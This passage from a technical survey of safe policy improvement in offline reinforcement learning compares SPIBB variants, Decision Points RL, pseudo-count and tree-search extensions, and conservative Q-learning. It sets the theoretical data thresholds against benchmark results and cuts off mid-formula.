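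The algorithm treats the stretch from one decision point to the next as a single step, estimates the rewards and transitions of these steps from the log, and looks for the best combination of approved actions across the decision points.

In the four-action state, suppose the estimated values are average returns under the baseline. The average over all 287 visits is then about 1.05. Action 1 has plenty of data, but its value of 1.0 is below this average, so the algorithm rejects it. Action 2 is the only approved action, so it receives a probability of 1.

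The algorithm thus drops actions 3 and 4 entirely, which goes further than Π_≤b-SPIBB. It still has a safety theorem because it never relies on a separate estimate for action 3. It compares the average for action 2 with the average for the whole state, and both averages use at least N∧ observations. A misleading result for action 3 affects the comparison only through its share of the state's average.

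With rewards that are never negative and returns of at most V_max, the theorem of Sharma and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ≥ −(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (1 / N∧) · ln( C / δ ) )

C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. The last line of the proof has 1/(2N∧), but the preceding steps support only the weaker version with 1/N∧.

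This bound has no 2^|S| term, because the proof uses average returns and doesn't need the probability of every next state. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the factor that multiplies V_max/((1 − γ)√N∧) is 28.6 in SPIBB's penalty and at most 2.8 here. Part of the difference comes from the constant 4 in SPIBB's theorem, which may be larger than necessary.

The proof treats C as fixed, although C depends on the same log as the returns. Replacing C with the total number of pairs avoids this problem and widens the bound only slightly, by about 20% if 10 of 100 pairs have enough data.

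### What each method gives up

Π_b-SPIBB can't stop taking an uncertain action, however bad it looks. If actions 3 and 4 in the example were both worth −3, the baseline would earn 0.26 in that state, Π_b-SPIBB would earn 0.36, and Decision Points RL would earn 1.2 by always taking action 2.

But Decision Points RL and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB judge each action by what happens when the baseline takes over afterwards. They can therefore miss improvements that require two changes at once. Suppose that a hospital operates on half of its patients. Patients without an operation have a return of 2. After an operation, 90% receive the usual aftercare and have a return of 0, while 10% receive a different kind and have a return of 10. The average return after an operation is then only 1, although an operation with the better aftercare is by far the best treatment. With unlimited data and no discounting,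 the methods would choose as follows:

| Method | Patients who have an operation | Aftercare | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 50% | Mostly the usual kind | 1.5 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | 100% | The better kind | 10 |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 50% | The better kind | 6 |
| Decision Points RL | 0% | None needed | 2 |

Π_b-SPIBB finds the best policy because it plans with the estimated model, in which the operation is worth 10 once the aftercare has changed. With a log of 1,000 patients, about 50 would have received the better aftercare, which is enough at N∧ = 20. If the log held only ten such cases, Π_b-SPIBB would have to keep the baseline's aftercare, so it would stop operating.

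Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB can improve the aftercare but cannot operate on more than half of the patients, because patients in the log did worse with an operation than without one. Decision Points RL rules out operations altogether for the same reason. More data from the same baseline would not change either result.

A second update could help Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Once the hospital has used the new policy for a while, its log will contain good results after operations, and the algorithm can then extend operations to all patients. A second update can't help Decision Points RL in this way, because a hospital that follows its policy no longer performs operations and collects no further data on aftercare.

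## How far apart are the proven guarantees and the observed behaviour?

Users of SPIBB can calculate the count threshold N∧ from the theorem or pick one that has worked in experiments. In the small grid where Laroche and colleagues tested the method, the calculated value is more than a million times the thresholds that worked.

### What the theory demands in a small grid

The grid has 25 states and 4 actions. The learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner. Each action moves it in the intended direction with probability 0.75, to each side with probability 0.1, and backwards with probability 0.05. At γ = 0.95, the best policy has a return of 0.6 and the baseline policy has a return of 0.4.

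The simplest method adopts the best policy in the estimated model. From a theorem by Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues derive that this is safe if every state-action pair has at least

N∧ = 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

observations. No return in the grid can exceed 1, so V_max is 1. With δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of ζ = 0.1, which is half the gap between the baseline and the best policy, the formula gives

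N∧ = 8 / (0.01 · 0.0025) · 25.6 ≈ 8.2 million

This requirement applies to each of the 100 state-action pairs, so even a log that covered them equally would need 820 million steps. An episode under the baseline lasts roughly 20 steps, so the log would need about 40 million episodes, whereas the largest logs in the experiment had 10,000.

SPIBB doesn't require enough data on every state-action pair, but the error term in its theorem is twice as large, so the same tolerance needs a threshold N∧ four times as high, about 32.8 million. The main experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20. At N∧ = 20 the error term is 128, while the largest possible loss is 0.4, the baseline's whole return. The theorem doesn't rule out even this total loss until N∧ reaches about 2 million.

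The tolerance ζ and the discount factor γ affect these numbers most. Halving ζ quadruples the requirement, and raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 25.

The requirement is so high because the proof allows for the worst case at every step. It assumes that each estimate is as wrong as the concentration inequality permits, that all errors favour the wrong policy, and that any misplaced probability can lower the return by the full V_max. In the grid, errors partly cancel. A wrong estimate also usually means the learner lands one square away from where the model predicts, which changes its return by a few hundredths rather than 1.

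### How the experiments measured safety

For each log size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes, Laroche and colleagues measured the true returns of the 100,000 policies each method learned. They report the mean return and the 1% CVaR, which is the mean return of the worst 1,000 policies.

If the 1% CVaR is at least as high as the baseline's return, fewer than 1% of the policies are worse than the baseline. With 100,000 runs, chance can shift this percentage by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. For this one grid, such a result is stronger evidence of safety than the criterion requires at ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05.

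A method can satisfy the criterion even if its 1% CVaR is below the baseline. Suppose one policy in 1,000 never reaches the goal and all the others improve on the baseline by 0.02. The failure rate is 0.1%, but the 1% CVaR is 0.378, below the baseline's 0.4.

The results in the grid were:

| Method | Mean return | 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | Above the baseline, but far from the best policy | Very poor, sometimes even with large logs |
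| Robust MDP | Worse than the estimated model | Too low to appear on the published graph |
| Reward penalty | Among the best | Below the baseline with small logs |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Slightly better than the estimated model with large logs | Nearly safe |
| Π_b-SPIBB | Close to the best | Safe, except with a low threshold and 10 episodes |
| Π_≤b-SPIBB | Among the best | Above the baseline |

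The robust MDP produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and did not head for the goal. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the best policy when the logs were large.

In a second version of the test, a policy that chose actions at random collected the logs. The estimated model alone then gave safe policies with 100 or more episodes, which supports the explanation that its failures came from actions that the baseline rarely takes. SPIBB still did better than the other methods, although its theorem doesn't apply to logs from a policy other than the baseline. It was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or lower and the logs had 20 episodes or fewer.

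### Tuned settings and missing safety tests

None of the methods ran with the settings its theory requires. For the reward penalty, the formula gives about 141/√N(s, a) per step in this grid (the paper gives 100/√N(s, a)). Laroche and colleagues used 0.003/√N(s, a), which is tens of thousands of times smaller. The learner avoided the goal when the coefficient was 0.004 or more, and behaved as if there were no penalty when it was 0.002 or less. A user who can't test policies in the true environment has no way to find such a narrow range.

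The experiments used δ = 0.9 for high-confidence policy improvement, after trying values from 0.1 to 1, so the lower bound on a candidate's return had to hold with a probability of only 10%. Such a bound lies above the estimate, by about 1.28 standard errors in a large sample, and therefore favours candidates with uncertain returns. The algorithm then picked whichever of 11 mixtures of a trained policy and the baseline had the highest bound. The nearly safe result in the table is therefore no evidence about the guarantee that Thomas and colleagues proved, which covers a single candidate and which users would normally apply with a δ of about 0.05.

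The robust MDP and the reward penalty are only proven safe if a final test compares the new policy with the baseline. In these experiments, that test failed every time, so using it would have made both methods perfectly safe but kept them from ever improving on the baseline. The robust MDP, for example, would have returned the baseline for any log of fewer than 50,000 episodes. Laroche and colleagues therefore left the tests out and reported the untested policies.

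The comparison is still informative because people who use these methods on small logs face the same choice. It also gave the competitors an advantage, since each ran with the best setting the researchers found. But the methods compared, including SPIBB with a threshold of 20, are rules of thumb derived from theorems.

### Good baselines are harder to improve safely

To vary the environment and the baseline, Laroche and colleagues generated random environments with 4 actions and 4 possible successors for each state-action pair. According to the main text, these had 50 states, but the appendix says 25. The only reward was 1 for reaching a goal, which they placed in the state that was hardest to reach. They set the baseline's return to

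ρ(π_b, M) = η · (best return) + (1 − η) · (return of a random policy)

with η between 0.1 and 0.9. To construct a baseline, they softened the optimal policy and then shifted probability from the best actions to others until the return dropped to the target.

With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), almost any use of the data improved on the baseline. The estimated model and the reward penalty did best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was too cautious with small logs but caught up when the logs were larger.

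With a good baseline (η = 0.9), there was little room to improve and a policy could do much worse. Π_≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean, but the reward penalty, Π_b-SPIBB and the estimated model were close. In the worst 1% of runs, only the SPIBB methods were safe, and even Π_≤b-SPIBB became slightly unsafe at η = 0.9 when its threshold was too low. The penalty that had worked in the grid was unsafe here whenever the baseline was good or the log was small.

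Laroche and colleagues point out that some of the losses at η = 0.9 are small in absolute terms. On their scale, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best policy, a score of −0.5 at η = 0.9 still means a return 85% of the way from the random policy to the best one. They add that the theory predicts such losses, since it guarantees safety only up to a tolerance ζ. However, with N∧ = 10 the error term in the theorem is above 180 and no return exceeds 1, so any result would have been consistent with the theorem.

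### An independent benchmark

Scholl and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer methods, using 10,000 runs per setting. Their first test used random environments with a good baseline. Because this baseline is derived from the optimal policy, they added a second goal after constructing it to reduce its advantage. Their second test, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and 5 actions. A boat on a river earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but must start again if it goes over the edge. The baseline steers the boat to the middle of the river and paddles against the current there, with 10% random actions. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a random policy and 43.1 for the best one.

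The comparison also included DUIPI, an earlier method that estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value. Like the reward penalty and R-MIN, DUIPI lowers the value of uncertain actions, whereas the SPIBB methods restrict which policies the algorithm may choose.

Lowering values gave the best mean returns, especially with large logs. Restricting the policies gave better results in the worst 1% of runs, although DUIPI did better than these methods on large logs from the random environments. In Wet Chicken, DUIPI estimated the variance poorly and did much worse.

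Among the SPIBB methods, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which has no proven guarantee, did best in both tests, followed by Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the corrected version with a proof, was slightly behind, and the two original SPIBB methods came last.

These rankings also come from tuned settings. The best thresholds for SPIBB were 10 and 7. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB did best in Wet Chicken with δ = 1 and a budget of β = 1. With those settings, its theorem guarantees nothing, because it limits the loss to 800 points with a probability of at least zero, and every return in this environment lies between 0 and 80.

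Scholl and colleagues therefore ran Wet Chicken again with settings that give a meaningful bound. The bound allowed a loss of up to 8 points, more than a quarter of the baseline's return. For Π_b-SPIBB, they calculated a threshold of 1,832,114. This figure corresponds to δ = 0.95, while the stated δ = 0.05 gives about 2.07 million. With either threshold, Π_b-SPIBB would return the baseline unless the log had far more than 10 million steps, so they left the method out.

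The remaining methods started from a baseline with 20% random actions and a return of 29.5. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the guaranteed return was 21.5 at every log size. The table gives its 1% CVaR with two error functions, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one that uses the observed variance:

| Steps in the log | Hoeffding | Observed variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
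| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

A million steps is an average of 8,000 for each state-action pair. Even then, the theorem for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB allowed a loss of up to 8 points, while the worst 1% of its policies gained between 2.6 and 5.9 points on average. All the bounds held in every run, although they only had to hold in 99%. Halving the maximum allowed loss to 4 points reduced the 1% CVaR at a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality, and from 35.4 to 33.2 with the observed variance.

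Only DUIPI's bound rose clearly above the baseline, and only in the logs with 500,000 steps or more. But this bound is not proven, because it assumes normally distributed values, ignores correlations between state-action pairs and approximates how errors spread through the model. The bound for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB isn't strictly proven in this test either, because the log was one long trajectory, so the returns that the method averages are not independent.

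### Tighter bounds

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the large term 2^|S| from the logarithm by rewriting each transition as a series of steps, each with only two outcomes.

Suppose a treatment leads to recovery, no change or relapse with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the rewritten environment, the treatment leads to recovery with probability 0.5 and otherwise to an auxiliary state. From there, the process moves to no change with probability 0.6 and to relapse with probability 0.4, so the overall probability of no change is still 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3. Auxiliary states offer only one action, give no reward and add no discounting, so every policy has the same return as before. The same method works for the log. If 5 of 10 patients recovered, 3 didn't change and 2 relapsed, the auxiliary state has 5 observations, 3 of which lead to no change.

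The rewriting adds states, up to a total of |S|²|A|, but their number only appears inside the logarithm. In exchange, 2^|S| becomes 2². Engelen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on parametric structure, give the resulting threshold for SPIBB. With a misprinted ζ corrected to ζ², it is

N∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln( 8 |S|² |A|² / δ )

Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a second bound. Since every step now has two outcomes, they can replace the general concentration inequality with a calculation for a single unknown probability, using the beta distribution. For 4 actions, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the three formulas give these thresholds:

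| States | Original SPIBB | Two outcomes per step | Two outcomes, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 million | 18.3 million | 13.3 million |
| 250 | 235 million | 24.2 million | 19.0 million |
| 2,500 | 2.2 billion | 30.1 million | 24.8 million |

The original threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with its logarithm. The new thresholds are far lower in large environments, but in the 25-state grid they are lower by a factor of at most 2.5. A move in the grid leads to at most four squares, so 2²⁵ in the original formula can be replaced with 2⁴, and that change alone lowers the threshold to 14.2 million.

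The beta version seems to give a Bayesian interval, because its formula uses the posterior of a probability after N∧/2 successes in N∧ trials, starting from a uniform prior. The other two columns use a frequentist inequality.

The rewriting is used only in the proof. The algorithm still runs on the original log, and at a given threshold it returns the same policy as before, with a smaller guaranteed ζ. Wienhöft and colleagues report clear reductions in the data needed on three standard benchmarks. But at N∧ = 20 in the grid, the two-outcome formula lowers the error term only from 128 to 96, still far above any possible loss.

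### Known structure

Pooling data from similar situations can further reduce the data needed. In the grid, an action has the same 75%, 10%, 10% and 5% pattern in every inner square, but SPIBB estimates the pattern separately for each state-action pair. Engelen and colleagues let the user declare which pairs follow the same pattern, without having to know its probabilities. Their method, parametric SPIBB, adds up the observations of all pairs that share a pattern, estimates the pattern once, and compares the total count with N∧.

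The nine inner squares have 36 state-action pairs with a common pattern. If their data is pooled, the 13.3 million observations the beta version requires can come from all 36 pairs combined, or about 370,000 from each. The tighter bound and the pooling together reduce the original requirement for these pairs by a factor of nearly 90, but the reduced requirement is still thousands of times higher than the thresholds in the experiments.

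A second technique removes actions without using any data, based only on the rewards and the list of possible successors for each action. If one action returns at least 5 even when every transition goes badly, and another returns at most 3 even when every transition goes well, no optimal policy takes the second action, so SPIBB doesn't need data on it. A more exact version of this check proved impractical. For a single state-action pair in the grid, one solver took 6 hours to determine that the pair could not be removed, and another had not finished after 12 hours.

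Engelen and colleagues tested the methods on five benchmarks with 1,024 runs each, mostly with N∧ = 200. In the grid and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling cut the data needed for a given performance by more than a factor of 100. Removing actions saved about as much data in a simplified Pac-Man, where no two pairs had a known common pattern. Only the taxi benchmark benefited from both techniques, and combining them saved the most data there. These savings are in the data the algorithm needs to find a better policy at a fixed threshold, not in the data needed for a useful guarantee.

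In three of the five benchmarks, some policies performed worse than the baseline, and pooling also made these losses larger. With pooling, a single wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed these losses and kept most of the saving.

Engelen and colleagues report that all observed losses stayed within the permitted ζ. In rock-paper-scissors, ζ was 41.36 at N∧ = 200. A game has 20 rounds, each worth between −1 and +1, so two policies can differ by at most 40 points, and a ζ of 41.36 excludes no possible loss. At N∧ = 1,000, ζ was 19.09, which excludes some losses but still permits one of almost half the 40-point range.

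### What a safe 1% CVaR shows

The grid experiment shows precisely how rarely SPIBB produces a policy worse than the baseline, but only for this baseline, this grid, and the log sizes and thresholds tested. A clinic would need to know the same about its own patients, but it can't repeat the experiment because that would require knowing how those patients respond to every policy.

A small change in the environment can make a safe threshold unsafe. Suppose a clinic's standard drug earns a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to a relapse. A new drug earns 1 at every healthy step but causes a permanent relapse with probability 0.03, after which all rewards are zero. The baseline gives the new drug at 5% of the steps. At γ = 0.95, the returns are:

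- baseline policy: 17.6
- standard drug only: 18.0
- new drug only: 12.7

If the log contains exactly 20 uses of the new drug, the probability that none of them led to a relapse is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. When none did, the estimated return of the new drug is 20, so SPIBB with N∧ = 20 gives it to every patient at every step, and the clinic loses 28% of its return. A threshold that was safe in the grid therefore fails in more than half of such logs, even though this environment is much smaller. Simulations with the estimated model would not reveal the problem, because that model contains no relapses.

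The example also shows how loose the theorem is. A threshold of about 100 would keep the failure probability below 5%, but the original SPIBB formula requires about 33 million observations for a tolerance of 1 point, even with only two states. Part of the gap between theory and experiment arises because a theorem must cover environments harder than the benchmarks, but most of it in this case comes from the worst-case steps in the proof.

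Testing on many random environments gives broader evidence, but only about environments from the same generator. The random environments used by Laroche and colleagues all had a single positive reward at a goal, four successors per action and best policies that took about ten steps. None had a rewarding action that occasionally caused a permanent loss. The 1% CVaR also combines the runs from all environments at a given setting, so it could be above the baseline even if the method failed every time in a small fraction of environments. A user can't tell from the benchmark whether their own environment is one of them.

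## What remains of the guarantee with neural networks and large state spaces?

SPIBB counts the observations of each state-action pair to decide where the new policy may differ from the baseline. This works only if states repeat. If a state consists of real numbers such as position and speed, a new episode almost never passes through a state in the log. Every count the algorithm looks up is then 0, so it returns the baseline unchanged.

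Dividing the states into cells helps only when the state has few coordinates. Laroche and colleagues ran tests on a simulated helicopter with two position coordinates, two velocity coordinates and nine actions. Ten intervals per coordinate would give 10,000 cells and 90,000 cell-action pairs, so a log of 10,000 transitions would average one observation for every nine pairs.

### Pseudo-counts

A pseudo-count replaces the number of identical observations with a measure of how much similar experience the log contains. For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues add up similarities over all logged transitions i that used the same action:

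Ñ(s, a) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − distance(s, sᵢ))

Logged states at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the pseudo-count, which totals 1.7. Laroche and colleagues call this method a heuristic and chose it for its simplicity.

The formula gives a lot of weight to distant observations. The helicopter flies in a square with sides of length 1, yet two observations at a distance of 0.5 from the present state together count as one observation of it. Nearby states can also have very different values. Leaving the square at a distance of 0.1 from the target corner earns 6 points, while leaving it at a distance of 0.2 earns only 1.

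Other methods learn the pseudo-count from the data. One fits a model that assigns a probability to each state, then measures how much a state's probability rises after one more observation of that state. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), which is the count that would produce the same rise if the probabilities were ordinary frequencies. A rise from 0.010 to 0.011 gives a pseudo-count of about 10, and a rise from 0.010 to 0.020 gives about 1. Random network distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the logged states. A large error on a new state suggests that the state is unfamiliar. Both methods depend on how the model generalises as well as on the data.

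### SPIBB with a neural network

Deep Q-learning, or DQN, trains a neural network Q(s, a) to predict the return from each action. For a logged transition with reward r and next state s′, the network learns to match the target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The maximum picks out overestimated actions, just as a greedy learner does in the estimated model. SPIBB-DQN, the neural-network version by Laroche and colleagues, changes the target. Let B be the set of actions in s′ whose pseudo-count is below N∧, and let p be the baseline's total probability for the other actions. The new target is

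y = r + γ Σ_{a′ in B} π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + γ p max_{a′ not in B} Q(s′, a′)

In the earlier state with four actions, the estimated values were 1.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and the baseline took the last two actions, the uncertain ones, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. Ordinary DQN would value this state at 2.0 because of a single good result for the last action. SPIBB-DQN values it at 0.15 · 0.4 + 0.05 · 2.0 + 0.8 · 1.2 = 1.12.

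Laroche and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, these targets have exactly one solution, the value function that ordinary SPIBB computes. The result requires exact counts and a separate value for every state-action pair. A neural network shares its weights between states, so fitting one value changes others.

The part of the safety proof that still holds is that wherever the new policy copies the baseline, the corresponding terms in the difference between their returns are zero, however many states there are. But the concentration inequality no longer applies, because it requires N∧ independent observations of the same state-action pair. A pseudo-count of 20 may come from 40 observations of states half a square away. More such observations reduce the noise in the estimate but don't remove the error from using other states. The bound also contains 2^|S|, which is infinite in a continuous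 state space. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that their version for neural networks has no safety guarantee.

### The helicopter test

The helicopter starts in the lower left part of the square and must leave it near the upper right corner. The reward for leaving ranges from −1 to 10, and flying too fast ends the episode with −1. To get an imperfect baseline, Laroche and colleagues trained a DQN in the simulator, stopped training early and randomised its choices. They then generated 20 logs each of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions and trained 15 networks on each log, which makes 300 runs per setting. Training used γ = 0.9, but the results are undiscounted final rewards.

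Ordinary DQN was clearly worse than the baseline on average. With 10,000 transitions, its mean was −0.5 and its 10% CVaR (the mean of the worst 30 runs) was −1, the lowest possible value. SPIBB-DQN had a better mean than the baseline at every threshold from 1 upwards, and a better 10% CVaR from 8 upwards. The reward penalty was far below the baseline at every setting tried.

Part of DQN's unreliability came from training. In a preliminary test on a single log, networks with different random seeds learned very different policies. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results on the same log at thresholds of 4 or more. With neural networks, the failure probability δ therefore has to cover the randomness of both the training and the log.

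The 300 runs are weaker evidence about δ than runs from 300 separate logs would be, because they come from only 20 logs. The worst 30 runs could all come from two of them. Even if every policy had beaten the baseline, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 14% of logs.

The measured returns are also inexact because each policy flew for only 10,000 steps, which is why even the baseline has a 10% CVaR below its mean. In a stricter comparison on the same task, Nadjahi and colleagues report that SPIBB-DQN and a neural-network version of Soft-SPIBB, at their best settings, both had a 10% CVaR above the baseline's mean. The Soft-SPIBB version did better and was less sensitive to its setting. With 10,000 transitions, ordinary DQN had a mean of 0.22 in their test instead of −0.5, possibly because the logs differed. As in the grid, the researchers found the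 best settings by testing policies in the true environment.

Computing the pseudo-counts for 10,000 transitions took about 20 minutes. The time grows with the square of the log's size, so 30,000 transitions would take about three hours. The finished policy must also compare every new state with the log.

### A bound for neighbouring states

Sharma and colleagues extend Decision Points RL to continuous states and prove a bound. For a new state, the algorithm applies its approval rule to all logged states within a radius r of it and takes the approved action with the highest average return. Unlike the version for finite environments, it does not plan combinations of changes.

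With probability at least 1 − δ, according to their theorem, the loss relative to the baseline is at most

(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (1 / (2N∧)) · ln( m / δ ) ) + 3ε

Here m, the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-observed region, replaces the number of states, and ε is the largest difference in the value of an action between neighbouring states. A smaller radius reduces ε, which more data does not, but it also leaves each state with fewer neighbours.

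The last term is too small as stated, because errors caused by the radius can recur at every step. Suppose that a patient is in good or poor condition at each step, with equal probability and independently of earlier steps, and that the two conditions lie within one radius. Good condition adds 0.1 to the reward, and drug B adds 0.09 compared with drug A. The doctors give A to patients in good condition and B to the others. The average reward is 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B, so the algorithm gives everyone A. This lowers the overall average reward from 0.095 to 0.05. At γ = 0.95 the return drops by 0.9, while 3ε is only 0.3. Dividing 3ε by 1 − γ, as in the theorem's first term, would raise it to 6, which is larger than the drop.

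On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, only this algorithm produced a policy with a higher estimated return than the doctors'. The comparison relies on estimates from those records because nobody treated patients with these policies.

### Planning only from the states reached

Some environments have discrete states, and therefore meaningful counts, but too many states for SPIBB to process. Solving the value equations exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by computing the policy only for the system's current state.

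Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state and builds a tree of the states it reaches. Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, runs these simulations in the estimated model and chooses actions as follows:

1. In each simulated state, it adds up the baseline's probabilities for the uncertain actions. With this total probability, it takes one of them, in the baseline's proportions.
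2. Otherwise, it takes the well-observed action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + 2C √(ln n(s) / n(s, a)), where n counts simulated visits and C is a constant. The second term makes it try actions that it has rarely simulated.
3. After the last simulation, it applies SPIBB's rule to the current state, using the values estimated by the search.

In the four-action state, the search would spend 20% of its simulated visits on the two uncertain actions and use the other 80% to compare the remaining two. The system then samples the action it actually takes from the resulting probabilities and restarts the search from the next state.

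Castellini and colleagues prove that the tree search's policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. The bound on the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of simulations, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. With five uncertain and five well-observed actions per state and a depth of 10, this factor is 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a search with 10,000 simulations.

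A search that stops early still keeps part of the guarantee. SPIBB's penalty for model errors covers every policy that copies the baseline on uncertain state-action pairs, and tree search copies it there after any number of simulations. However, an unfinished search can return a policy that is worse than the baseline even in the estimated model, and this shortfall adds to ζ. A user can estimate the shortfall by simulating both policies in the model.

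The main test of scale was SysAdmin, in which an administrator looks after a ring of computers and can restart one at each step. Each machine either works or has failed, and it fails more often when its neighbours have failed. On a laptop, SPIBB could handle 10 machines (1,024 states), and a version that computes values more efficiently could handle 12. MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline with 35 machines, or about 34 billion states, and took about 12 seconds per decision with 4,000 simulations. Castellini and colleagues averaged these results over 20 runs, compared with 10,000 runs per setting in the Wet Chicken benchmark, where MCTS-SPIBB performed about as well as SPIBB.

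Faster planning doesn't make up for missing data. With a log of 5,000 trajectories and a threshold of 5 observations, the share of actions that met the threshold dropped from 98% with 4 machines to 4% with 35, and the improvements became smaller. The 4% can only refer to actions in states that appear in the log. If the trajectories had 15 steps, as in the other SysAdmin tests, at most 15,000 of the 1.2 trillion state-action pairs could reach the threshold.

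The guarantee that MCTS-SPIBB approaches is also vacuous at this size. With 34 billion states, the term ln 2^|S| in SPIBB's penalty is about 24 billion. The tighter formula based on two outcomes per step reduces the whole logarithm to about 61. But at a threshold of 5, the penalty is still about 20 V_max/(1 − γ), which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 2V_max.

Later work addresses both computing time and data. SDP-SPIBB updates the policy only for the relevant part of the state-action space. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues) tests it alongside tree search on four benchmarks. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that each part of a large system often depends on only a few others. In the ring, whether a machine works at the next step depends on its own state, the states of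 its two neighbours and whether the administrator restarts it. That gives 16 combinations per machine, or 560 unknown probabilities for 35 machines. Every logged step adds an observation for each machine.

Their algorithm coordinates many agents, in environments with up to 10⁴¹ states and 10¹⁶ joint actions. It can't list all the joint actions, so it draws one from the baseline. If the log contains too little data on any part of that action, the agents carry it out unchanged. Otherwise, the algorithm replaces it with the best well-observed joint action it can find. If the search finds the best such action, the probabilities are the same as SPIBB's. The proof of convergence assumes that the user knows which parts depend on each other and that the value of a joint action is a sum of terms for single agents and pairs of agents.

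### Conservative Q-learning

Many offline methods for neural networks don't count observations at all. They train the network to give low values to actions that the log does not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used method of this kind in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the version that they analyse, the network minimises the following expression, averaged over the logged states:

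α Σₐ [π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)] Q(s, a) + ½ Σₐ π_b(a | s) [Q(s, a) − y(s, a)]²

The second term fits the usual targets y. The first lowers the values of actions that the new policy takes more often than the baseline. If every state-action pair has its own value, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α [π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1]

Averaged over the new policy's actions, the penalty in state s is α times

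D(s) = Σₐ π(a | s)² / π_b(a | s) − 1

which is zero if the two policies agree. In the four-action state, D is 2.3 for a policy that always takes the second action (baseline probability 0.3) and 19 for one that always takes the fourth (0.05). If the episode ended after this one choice, the best policy at α = 0.1 would raise the fourth action's probability from 0.05 to 0.28. At α = 1 it would raise it only to 0.07. For given estimates, these results would be the same whether the log contained one observation of the fourth action or a thousand.

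The improvement bound brings the counts back. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most

ζ = c Σₛ d(s) √( |A| (D(s) + 1) / N(s) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

N(s) is the number of visits to state s in the log, d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits under the new policy in the estimated model, and c depends on δ, γ and the size of the rewards. As in SPIBB's theorem, ζ is a penalty for model errors minus the estimated improvement. The estimated improvement is at least α Σₛ d(s) D(s), because the learner could have kept the baseline, which has no penalty.

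The baseline π_b in this theorem is the set of action frequencies in the log, so N(s) π_b(a | s) equals N(s, a), and the fraction (D(s) + 1)/N(s) equals Σₐ π(a | s)²/N(s, a). The guarantee therefore gets weaker when the new policy favours rarely observed actions, even though the training penalty ignores the counts. It has the same form as the (ζ, δ) criterion, but it is nearly uninformative for continuous states, where N(s) is 1 for logged states and 0 for all others. In a state visited only once, π_b always repeats the logged action, which may be much worse than following the policy that collected the data. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact optimum, which training a neural network does not ensure.

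Sharma and colleagues constructed an environment where no strength of penalty works well. Of its ten actions, eight are very bad in ways that are hard to detect from the log, one is mediocre and is the baseline's usual choice, and one is the best. Conservative Q-learning chose the mediocre action when the penalty was strong and the bad ones when it was weak. Neither conservative Q-learning nor SPIBB was consistently safe there when judged by the worst 5% of results over many logs.

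### Relative pessimism

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the difference between the new policy and the baseline. This is the idea behind robust baseline regret, with a set of possible value functions in place of a set of environments. An "actor" proposes a policy π, and a "critic" proposes a value function f. Define

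L(π, f) = average over the log of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

where a is the logged action and f(s, π) is the average of f over the new policy's actions in s. L is the new policy's advantage over the baseline according to f. The critic chooses the f that minimises

L(π, f) + β E(π, f)

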